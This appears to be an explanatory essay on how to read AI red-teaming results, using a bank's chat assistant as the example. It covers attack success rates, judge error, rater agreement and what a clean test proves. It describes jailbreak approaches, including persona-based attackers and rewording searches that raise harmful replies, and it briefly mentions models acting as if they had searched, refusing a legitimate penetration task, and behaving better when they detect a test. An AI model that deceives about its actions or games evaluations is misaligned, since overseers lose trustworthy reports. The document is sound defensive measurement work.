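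Testers' qualifications predict their results less well than one might expect. P3, P5, P6 and P7 all listed the OSCP, a well-known penetration-testing certificate, but their scores ranged from 25.4 to 68.4. P9 ran a penetration-testing firm and had found critical flaws in software with at least half a million users, yet came seventh of the ten. Lin and colleagues defend certificates as a reliable sign of competence, but they rely on surveys of hiring and pay. Those surveys show that employers value certificates, not that certificate holders find more flaws. Although ten participants are too few to show that qualifications are useless, the bank would learn more by asking which systems the testers have broken before and how closely those resembled a chat assistant with access to accounts.

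It should also ask how well defended those earlier systems were. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. A tester who has broken only weak systems may therefore have few attacks that would work on a strong one.

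### Whether automated testers vary less

AI agents that choose their own attacks are less predictable than a program that sends a fixed list of attacks, which does the same thing whoever starts it. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, ran several such agents three times each on three practice applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. No agent found everything in a single run, and results changed between runs. Together, the three runs of an agent called Strix found nearly twice as many of the vulnerabilities as its average run. Another agent, PentAGI, used the same language model, but its false reports accumulated as its runs were combined.

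Choosing an agent is therefore much like choosing a tester. The same model, GPT-5, scored 53.2 on the university network inside ARTEMIS, 38.6 inside Codex and 19.4 inside CyAgent. Inside a fourth system, MAPTA, it refused the task and found nothing. A report that names only the model behind an automated test omits much of what identifies the tester.

Agents can also share blind spots. ARTEMIS missed the unprotected web page that eight of the ten professionals had found, because it worked through typed commands and did poorly at anything that needed a mouse. In later trials with hints, it found this flaw and three others it had missed, so its difficulty had been in locating the flaws rather than exploiting them. Typed commands helped with an old server controller, which used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page. The professionals gave up on it, but both configurations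 of ARTEMIS got in.

Combining different kinds of tool catches more of what each one misses than combining tools of the same kind. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a paper from the security company Snyk, compares its rule-based code scanner with AI reviewers on 20 applications. The scanner found 16 vulnerabilities that an AI agent had missed, mostly within single files. The agent found 12 that the scanner had missed, seven of which involved several files. None of the AI set-ups matched everything the scanner contributed. Snyk sells the scanner, so somebody else should repeat the comparison, but the pattern is plausible.

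Developers can try to vary automated attacks on language models by giving the attacker a persona. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), a system with the persona of a political strategist rewrote a prompt about male intellectual superiority as a request for studies that a campaign could interpret selectively. Attacks were more varied with personas than without. They were also more successful when the personas were based on expert red-teamers, but less successful when they were based on ordinary users. *PersonaTeaming* concedes that such personas are far from real expertise and experience, and can be stereotypes.

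If the bank runs one agent three times, it should not treat the runs as three testers. An agent that cannot use a mouse will miss the same web page on every run, so a capture-recapture estimate from those runs will leave that page out.

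## Reading and comparing attack success rates

Suppose the bank is choosing between two assistants, and their suppliers report attack success rates of 15 and 40 per cent. The board can't yet conclude that the assistant with the lower rate is safer, because the suppliers may have counted differently, made different requests or used different judges. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons fail for similar reasons.

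### What the rate estimates

An attack success rate measures how often attacks achieved particular goals in a particular test, so it is much narrower than the claim that one assistant is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy with a drug trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 per cent on the old one. Doctors use these figures to estimate future patients' chances, but they also have to decide whether survival is the right measure of a better treatment, given its side effects and cost. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, enrolling more patients would not have made the comparison valid.

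In red teaming, the threat model has to define what the rate is an estimate of. Chouldechova and colleagues give it three parts:

- Success criteria determine, for any request and response, whether the response is really one that the system should not give.
- A distribution of goals sets out which harmful requests the claim covers and how often each comes up.
- Conditions cover the attackers' access, resources, information and methods.

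For the bank, success might mean practical help in disguising where money came from. The goals would be the mix of requests that fraudsters make, and the conditions an ordinary login and one conversation. These three parts define a probability, α, that an attack on a goal drawn from the distribution succeeds. Testers can't observe α. They use a list of prompts in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the criteria, and the rate they get is an estimate of α. (Since α depends on the attacks as well as the system, a low rate may also mean that the attacks were weak.)

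A comparison of two attack success rates is sound if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its own probability.

### 392 tries against one

The main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang, Gupta and colleagues on attacking Llama 2, a model from Meta. Their method varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. They try each harmful request 392 times, taking eight responses at each of 49 settings. A scoring program picks the most promising response, and the request counts as a success if the judge accepts that response. They compared this with a rival method that adds a specially constructed string of characters to the request, for which they took only one response per request. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31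 for the rival.

If a request succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. A request that works once in a hundred tries is therefore almost certain to count as a success under the rule that allows 392 tries, but has a 1 per cent chance under the rule that allows one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives the rival attack 392 tries, using strings it had already produced during its search.

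They then reran the experiment. With one try per request, the success rate on the larger Llama 2 chat model stayed at about 20 per cent for all but the most random settings. With 49 tries, it rose as the settings became more random. An example with ten requests shows how this can happen. Under a predictable setting, the model always complies with two of them and never with the other eight. Under a random setting, it complies with each of the ten on one try in five. With one try per request, the success rate is 20 per cent under both settings. With 49 tries, it is still 20 per cent under the predictable setting but almost 100 per cent under the random one.

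Sophisticated attacks may owe much of their apparent success to repetition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, counting a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 tries worked, but they tried each plain request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each to one of the same models, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 per cent on that model, and most of the others less than 60. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different judges. Still, anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

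Real requests vary widely in difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, explains that the chance of never succeeding with a given request shrinks exponentially with more tries, but that the average of this chance across many requests shrinks more slowly, because some requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any single try. It suggests reporting how the chances of success vary across requests, which would let readers work out the attack success rate for any number of tries.

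The counting rule also involves other choices. Suppose the bank's testers try each of three attack methods once on each of ten planted accounts. Method A obtains accounts 1 to 4, method B obtains accounts 4 to 6, and method C obtains accounts 6 and 7.

| Counting rule | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Accounts obtained by the best single method | 4 of 10 | 40% |
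| Accounts obtained by any method | 7 of 10 | 70% |

A supplier could call any of these the attack success rate. Papers have used the same label, "Top-1", both for the best single method and for success by any method. The 40 per cent figure probably overstates how well method A would do on new accounts, because the testers picked it for doing best on these ten.

Attack success rates measured with different numbers of tries can still be compared if the system with the lower rate was given more tries. Suppose the old assistant complies with 30 per cent of requests on a single try, and the new one complies with only 10 per cent of the same requests after 50 tries. If the judge is equally accurate for both, the new assistant is more resistant to that attack, because extra tries cannot lower its rate. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the extra tries favoured the method they wanted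 to promote.

### Requests that are not harmful

Even with a fair counting rule, an attack success rate is misleading if the requests labelled harmful are actually harmless. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies' policies forbid. They reported that attacks using the political requests succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities.

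Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy probably in force then, which banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two. Most of the ten are questions about whether the model can do something, such as help to write posts for a campaign, and don't name a candidate or an issue. Replying with a request for details does not break the policy, though a judge may count the model's willingness to help as a successful attack. One request in the "adult content" category is only for tips on using adult dating apps.

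These verdicts are debatable. Several depend on whether general advice "facilitates" a campaign, and another reader might classify some borderline cases differently. But on any reasonable reading, the set is a poor test of the policy, and a supplier could improve its score by making the model refuse ordinary questions.

Comparing attack success rates across kinds of harm is also difficult, because nobody has checked that the requests in each category are equally hard to refuse. A higher rate for hate speech than for fraud may only mean that the hate-speech requests were subtler. The comparison makes more sense if both sets come from real user requests.

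Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, partly avoid this problem by using the same requests with and without an attack. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent under attack. A change of topic cannot explain this 7.57-point increase, but it may still not measure robustness alone, because three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. These models may have been robust, but Maple and colleagues also suggest that they could have failed to understand the disguised requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The judge may also have made mistakes.

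### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can miss a real success or count a failed attack as a success. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. If a share α of attacks really succeeds, then 1 − α fails. The judge flags TPR × α of all attacks correctly and FPR × (1 − α) wrongly. Adding these gives the rate that testers can expect to report:

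expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. In their example, half of the attacks on each system really succeed, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The error rates below follow from the results they give:

- System A has TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.3, so the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60.
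- System B has TPR = 0.76 and FPR = 0.16, so the expected rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.

Of 100 attacks on system A, 50 succeed and 50 fail. The judge correctly labels 45 of the successes and 35 of the failures, so it reports a 60% success rate. System B has the same true results, but the judge correctly labels 38 of the successes and 42 of the failures, so it reports 46%. The judge's accuracy is 80% on both systems, so a report that gave only its accuracy would not explain the 14-point gap.

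If the error rates are the same for both systems, the ranking stays correct as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, but the measured gap between them shrinks. With TPR − FPR = 0.6, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6. The bank could then trust which of its two suppliers ranks higher, even if it doesn't trust either measured rate.

A judge's error rate can differ between models, which is a practical problem when comparing attack success rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another of their tests, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 per cent, reversing the order. The type of attack can also affect the error rate, since adding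 nonsense characters to a request may produce confused answers that a judge mistakes for harmful ones.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on the same human-labelled responses. One set contained 330 responses that were not outright refusals, of which people had marked 73 as successful attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public test set, classified 85.5 per cent of them correctly, but only 64.7 per cent of the successes it reported were real. These figures imply that it flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Because the errors partly cancelled, it would have reported a success rate of 26 per cent when the true rate was 22 per cent. On a more robust system with a true success rate of 2 per cent, the same error rates would lead this judge to report about 13 per cent, because false positives would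 far outnumber missed successes.

The best judge in Mu's comparison, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with people on 92.3 per cent of responses in one set and 95.2 per cent in the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for four other judges, which did only slightly better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. But people had labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge should get right. Of the 6,642 labelled responses, 1,437, or 22 per cent, were actually harmful (the paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages). The result therefore applies to the harder cases, though a success rate depends on how these are judged.

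Panels of judges may not solve the problem, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Repeated tries make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 100, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 392 harmless responses is again 0.98. One attack in the study tried each request up to 10,000 times. On one small model, it had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request rather than stopping at the first.

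### Correcting for known error

Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for α:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B, so the false difference disappears. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges, with error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample.

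Suppose the bank's automated judge flags 200 of 1,000 attempts to get money-laundering advice, a reported rate of 20 per cent. The bank checks the judge on 100 real successes and 100 failures, and the judge flags 90 of the successes and 10 of the failures. The corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 12.5 per cent. Using Lee and colleagues' formula, which allows for uncertainty in both samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 4 to 19 per cent, if the attempts are independent. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected 20 per cent would be much narrower, from about 17.5 to 22.5 per cent, but would exclude the corrected estimate.

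The bank might do better without the automated judge. If people labelled 200 attempts chosen at random and found 25 successes, the estimate would also be 12.5 per cent, with a margin of only about 5 points either way. Finding 100 real successes for the check would probably take more reading than labelling those 200 attempts. On a set of chatbot comparisons, Lee and colleagues found that human labels alone gave more precise estimates than any of the seven automated judges they tried, although an automated judge did better on an easier task. Automated judges are most useful when they are very accurate and the true rate is not close to 0 or 100 per cent.

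The correction also becomes unreliable as the judge gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)². If the difference between the two rates falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the variance grows about 16-fold and the confidence interval becomes about four times as wide. When the difference is zero, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, and no correction is possible.

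If a judge misses every successful attack, it reports a success rate of zero and leaves no flagged results to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored agents handling transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present, and it reported none in one batch that contained real defects. A supplier that reports a zero success rate should therefore also say how often its judge detects a real success.

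The method of Lee and colleagues works even if successes are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, but it assumes the judge has the same error rates in both. This is a strong assumption when two systems differ in style. Suppose the bank averages the judge's rates for systems A and B (TPR = 0.83, FPR = 0.23) and uses them to correct both results. System A comes out at about 0.62 and system B at about 0.38, so the correction widens a false gap of 14 points to about 23. The bank needs a labelled sample from each system, and ideally for each type of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance in this detail.

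### When people disagree about harm

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that the labelers agree, or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. How much labelers agree depends heavily on the question they are asked.

Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that allows for chance, such as kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

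A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers agree on 90 per cent of responses. If each calls half of the responses harmful, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, and κ is 0.80. If each calls only 10 per cent harmful, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance, and κ falls to 0.44. Safety tests often produce far more of one label than the other, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports the plain percentage of agreement.

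Early red-teamers had trouble agreeing on what counted as a success. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), four people rated on a five-point scale how well attackers had made an assistant "say something bad", and their agreement was low (κ = 0.32). In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), agreement between people rose from 0.607 to 0.706 after they discussed the responses they disagreed on most. A simpler scale also helped, raising agreement between people and an automated judge from 0.539 on the full scale to 0.792 when the only choice was harmful or harmless.

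Specific criteria also seem to help. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers labelled 600 attempts and counted a success only if the response complied in practice and served the attacker's goal. If a request needed technical detail, the response also had to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess. Two people separately labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement was κ = 0.80. Without knowing the earlier verdicts, the team then relabelled every response on which the automated judge and the people had disagreed. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts judged only whether the final reply fulfilled the request, and gave identical labels to 91 of 100 conversations. These studies used different tasks and statistics, so their figures can't be used to rank them.

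Agreement between raters can also vary with the system they are judging. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful responses were. Their agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.799 overall, but ranged from 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.818 for GPT-4o. Claude's responses may have been more ambiguous, or so many of them may have been harmless that the statistic fell, as in the example of the two reviewers.

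The remedy depends on why reviewers disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes mistakes in carrying out the task from policies that can be read in more than one way. A reviewer who rates the user's question instead of the model's answer needs clearer instructions. But two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a ban on "offensive language" covers a lesson that quotes a slur, and in that case the policy needs rewriting.

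Some disagreement would remain even with better wording, because people differ about what harms them. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people from different demographic groups to rate how harmful or offensive they found a set of images, from 0 to 4. Group averages ranged from 0.77 to 1.2. A majority vote would turn such ratings into a single label, but it would also make the majority's view the success criterion. The bank might reasonably let its compliance staff define money-laundering advice, but for insulting replies it would be better to ask the customers who might receive them.

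Perfect agreement among reviewers does not make an attack success rate valid. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a rule reviewers could apply without dispute.

### Red teaming that looks for examples

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming aims to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, rather than to measure anything. One recovered account number is enough for that purpose, whatever the counting rule. Their argument applies mainly when testers calculate rates that somebody might compare.

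When a supplier turns such a search into a percentage, the figure reflects what the testers chose to pursue, because testers looking for examples follow promising leads and drop dull ones. Even a careful reader can seldom correct for this afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. For their own comparison, the team had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

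## Weighing a test that found nothing

Suppose the bank's testers finish without recovering any planted account numbers. A very simple test makes it easiest to work out how much this should reassure the board. In this test, someone sends the assistant 520 prompts, each chosen independently from the same source, and a judge who makes no mistakes finds no leak in the replies.

### The rule of three

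If the assistant leaks on a share p of such prompts, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The bank can look for the leak rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 520 prompts this gives 0.57 per cent, or one leak in 174. The bank can say with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate is below this limit, because at any higher rate the test would have caught a leak more than 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the shortcut 3/n the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when somebody reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out only death rates above about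 3 per cent.

A limit of 0.57 per cent still allows many leaks. As Kaur points out, a system that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass this test 59 per cent of the time, since 0.999^520 = 0.59. In a million similar conversations with the bank's customers, that system would leak about 1,000 times.

These limits are also hard to combine. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism built into the rule grows when people combine several results. Suppose the assistant handles balances, transfers and cards, and each function passes 300 prompts without a leak. Each then has a limit of 1 per cent. Adding the limits gives a 3 per cent risk for a customer who uses all three functions, but the results together limit the sum of the leak rates to about 1 per cent. If the sum were 3 per cent, the chance of three clean results would be only about 1 in 8,000. Winkler,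 Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, also warn against using upper limits in later decisions. They advise people to state what they believed before the test and how uncertain they still are after it.

### How far a clean result moves the odds

The board had some opinion of the assistant before the test, and Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how far a clean result should change it. This is the chance of the result if the system is too risky, divided by its chance if the system is acceptable. For n clean prompts:

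likelihood ratio = [(1 − risky rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

The new odds that the system is too risky are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose the board would reject a leak rate of 1 per cent, would accept 0.5 per cent, and thinks the two equally likely. A run of 520 prompts without a leak is 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 7 per cent. If the board has to decide between 0.1 and 0.05 per cent instead, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44 per cent. Between 0.01 and 0.005 per cent, it falls only to 49 per cent.

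In that last case, a single leak among the 520 prompts would matter much more, raising the probability of the higher rate to 66 per cent. Kaur calculates that, for 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure only if the risky rate is above about 0.13 per cent. Clean tests are therefore least informative about rare failures, which include many of the catastrophic ones.

### Which claims a clean test supports

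Kaur also starts with a claim and calculates how many clean prompts it needs. Each column of this table gives a rate that the board would find too risky, and the acceptable rate is half that.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that the system is risky are halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A risky system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
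| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testers who can run at most 100,000 independent prompts cannot reach any number in the last column. If the risky rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from that many prompts reduces the odds by less than half. For failures this rare, Kaur advises the field to stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

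Which row the bank needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let L be how many times worse it is to launch a risky system than to delay an acceptable one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the system is risky. The bank should launch only if the likelihood ratio is no higher than

τ = 1 / (L × O)

If a leaking assistant would cost the bank 100 times as much as a needless delay, and the board starts from even odds, τ is 0.01. The bottom row of the table then applies, so the bank needs 915 clean prompts for a leak rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If good earlier evidence had already brought the odds down to 1 to 10, τ would be 0.1, and 458 prompts would be enough for the 1 in 100 rate. Somebody has to defend the starting odds, because an overconfident board could otherwise justify a very small test.

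Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security firm's laboratory. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, which makes the table easy to check. Setting the acceptable rate at half the risky one matters little, since comparing the risky system with one that never fails would only halve the numbers in the three rows about odds. The choice of column is the weak point, because the paper assumes its failure rates and nobody has good figures for how often a model would give real help with, say, a biological weapon. A board can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing the column for the highest rate it could not tolerate, rather than guessing the true rate.

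Public test sets are large enough to support some of these claims. Seven of the eight that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result could support the second claim at a rate of 1 in 100. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to support it at 1 in 1,000. The largest has 2,100 items, but they are multiple-choice questions about safety, so a perfect score would not show how the model responds to an attack.

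### What counts as one trial

All these numbers refer to independent trials, but the prompts in a test set are often variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. If the 520 prompts came from 52 templates with ten versions each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the test would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts. The limit on the leak rate would rise from 0.57 to about 1.1 per cent. If the assistant treated all ten versions of a template identically, the test would be equivalent to only 52 independent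 prompts and the limit would be nearly 6 per cent. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide, and recommends that testers also report a limit from a statistical model that represents the families directly.

A skilled tester's prompts depend on each other even more, because she chooses each one based on the last reply. Kaur therefore counts the tester's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial requires somebody else to start without the first tester's notes, or an automated attacker to start again with a new random seed.

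Suppose twelve testers attack the assistant separately, sending 200 prompts each, and none of them succeeds. The 95 per cent limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22

The bank can say only that a campaign of that strength has less than a 22 per cent chance of success. Counting all 2,400 prompts as trials would give a limit of 0.12 per cent, nearly 180 times lower. If ten equally able fraudsters each had a 22 per cent chance and worked separately, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92 per cent.

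The bank hired only four testers. If they worked separately and all failed, the limit is 53 per cent. If they shared notes, they ran only one campaign, so the limit is 95 per cent and the board learns almost nothing from the result.

The calculation also treats the testers as interchangeable, although the ten professionals on the university network differed greatly. If the bank picked its testers at random from some pool, the limit applies to the average chance of success in that pool. A pool with an average of 22 per cent could include a few people who would nearly always get in.

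### Tests that break good and bad systems alike

A few campaigns can still provide strong evidence if they would probably have broken an unsafe system but not an acceptable one. To allow for this, Kaur replaces the failure rates in the likelihood ratio with two chances. The first, q₁, is the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe system, and q₀ is the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns without success:

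likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

The table applies this to a board that starts from even odds. The first four rows use Kaur's illustrative rates, and the last row is for an invented weak team.

| Chance of breaking an unsafe system | Chance of breaking an acceptable system | Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
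| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 | 50% |
| 5% | 1% | 1 | 0.96 | 49% |

One red-team campaign of the kind in the top row that finds nothing provides about as much evidence as 4,400 test-set prompts with no failures, when the prompts are used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent.

The team in the fourth row breaks 90 per cent of unsafe systems, but its failure to break a system is no evidence that the system is acceptable. Acceptable systems can still be broken. The team may be able to get some trivial breach of policy out of any model, or its judge may count harmless replies as successes. When such a team fails, it fails by chance, and it is as likely to fail against an unsafe system as against an acceptable one.

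A red team's failure to break a system can be good evidence that the system is acceptable, even if the team breaks most systems of both kinds. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the team fails against acceptable systems than against unsafe ones. A team that breaks 99 per cent of unsafe systems and 90 per cent of acceptable ones fails ten times as often against the acceptable ones, so its failure is good evidence. A team that breaks 99 per cent of both fails equally often against each, so its failure is no evidence either way. Measuring attack success only on unsafe systems would not distinguish the two teams.

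Testers could estimate q₁ by attacking a system with a known flaw, although the estimate will be too high if the real target behaves better when it detects a test. Estimating q₀ is harder, because they need a system they already know is acceptable.

### Attackers do not choose prompts at random

The main objection to applying the rule of three to security is that the rule assumes random sampling, whereas attackers search for flaws. Suppose the assistant leaks whenever somebody asks about a joint account whose other holder has died, which happens in one ordinary conversation in a million. A test of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations would miss the flaw about 90 per cent of the time, but a fraudster who finds it will use it in every conversation from then on. Kaur accepts that without some assumption linking the test prompts to the prompts in real use, a clean result sets no limit on the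 failure rate in use.

Even a very simple search over wordings can make a harmful reply much easier to find. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply to the original wording roughly once in 8 million tries, and to the most effective rewording 28 per cent of the time. Somebody who kept repeating the original wording would probably give up long before it worked, even though trying all 25 rewordings a few times each would probably succeed within minutes.

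Counting campaigns instead of prompts partly addresses this objection, because each campaign is a search. But the resulting limit applies only to future attackers who are about as skilled as the testers and work separately. Once one attacker publishes a working method, the others no longer have to find it.

Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, in which one program feeds generated inputs to another to try to make it fail. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough. The company's staff said they decided mostly from experience, so the certificate depended partly on tacit judgement about when to stop.

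Böhme prefers to estimate the remaining risk from how much new program behaviour the fuzzer is still finding. If it has tried n inputs and seen f₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once, the chance that the next input produces a new kind is about f₁/n. With 10,000 inputs and five kinds seen once, this is 0.05 per cent. If no input has caused an error so far, the chance that the next one does should be no higher than that.

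This method assumes that the fuzzer keeps choosing inputs in the same way, but good fuzzers adjust their choices based on earlier results. *STADS* (2018), which sets out the method in more detail, found that this adjustment distorts the estimates considerably at the start of a run, and less as discoveries slow down. A human red team's discoveries may never slow down steadily, since one tester's new idea can open up a whole class of attacks.

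### What thirty years of reliable software suggest

Engineers had asked how much a clean test proves long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software was as reliable as that. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer had no opinion of it beforehand. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

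t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. For an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it would need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

Other evidence gives only limited help. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all n of its earlier uses, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes this is 86 per cent, which is much too low for an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but will test for only 1,000. That observer must more or less believe the program is that reliable before the test, which adds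 very little.

Their argument about repairs applies to red teaming. A repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without failure before they can be confident that it is even as good as the original. If the bank's engineers fix a leak and the testers find that the old attack no longer works, the board has a clean result for that attack but not yet for the repaired assistant as a whole.

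Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent ones first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

All these calculations concern accidental failures and assume that the tests resemble real use. A security claim must also account for attackers. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

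### Estimating failures too rare to observe

AI developers can collect far more data than a team of testers, because they have records of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had held with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. An automated judge then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

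For nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did as well as the simulation method or better. But the method produces forecasts that developers can check after release, which red-team reports rarely do. It will probably miss very rare failures, however. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about one in ten.

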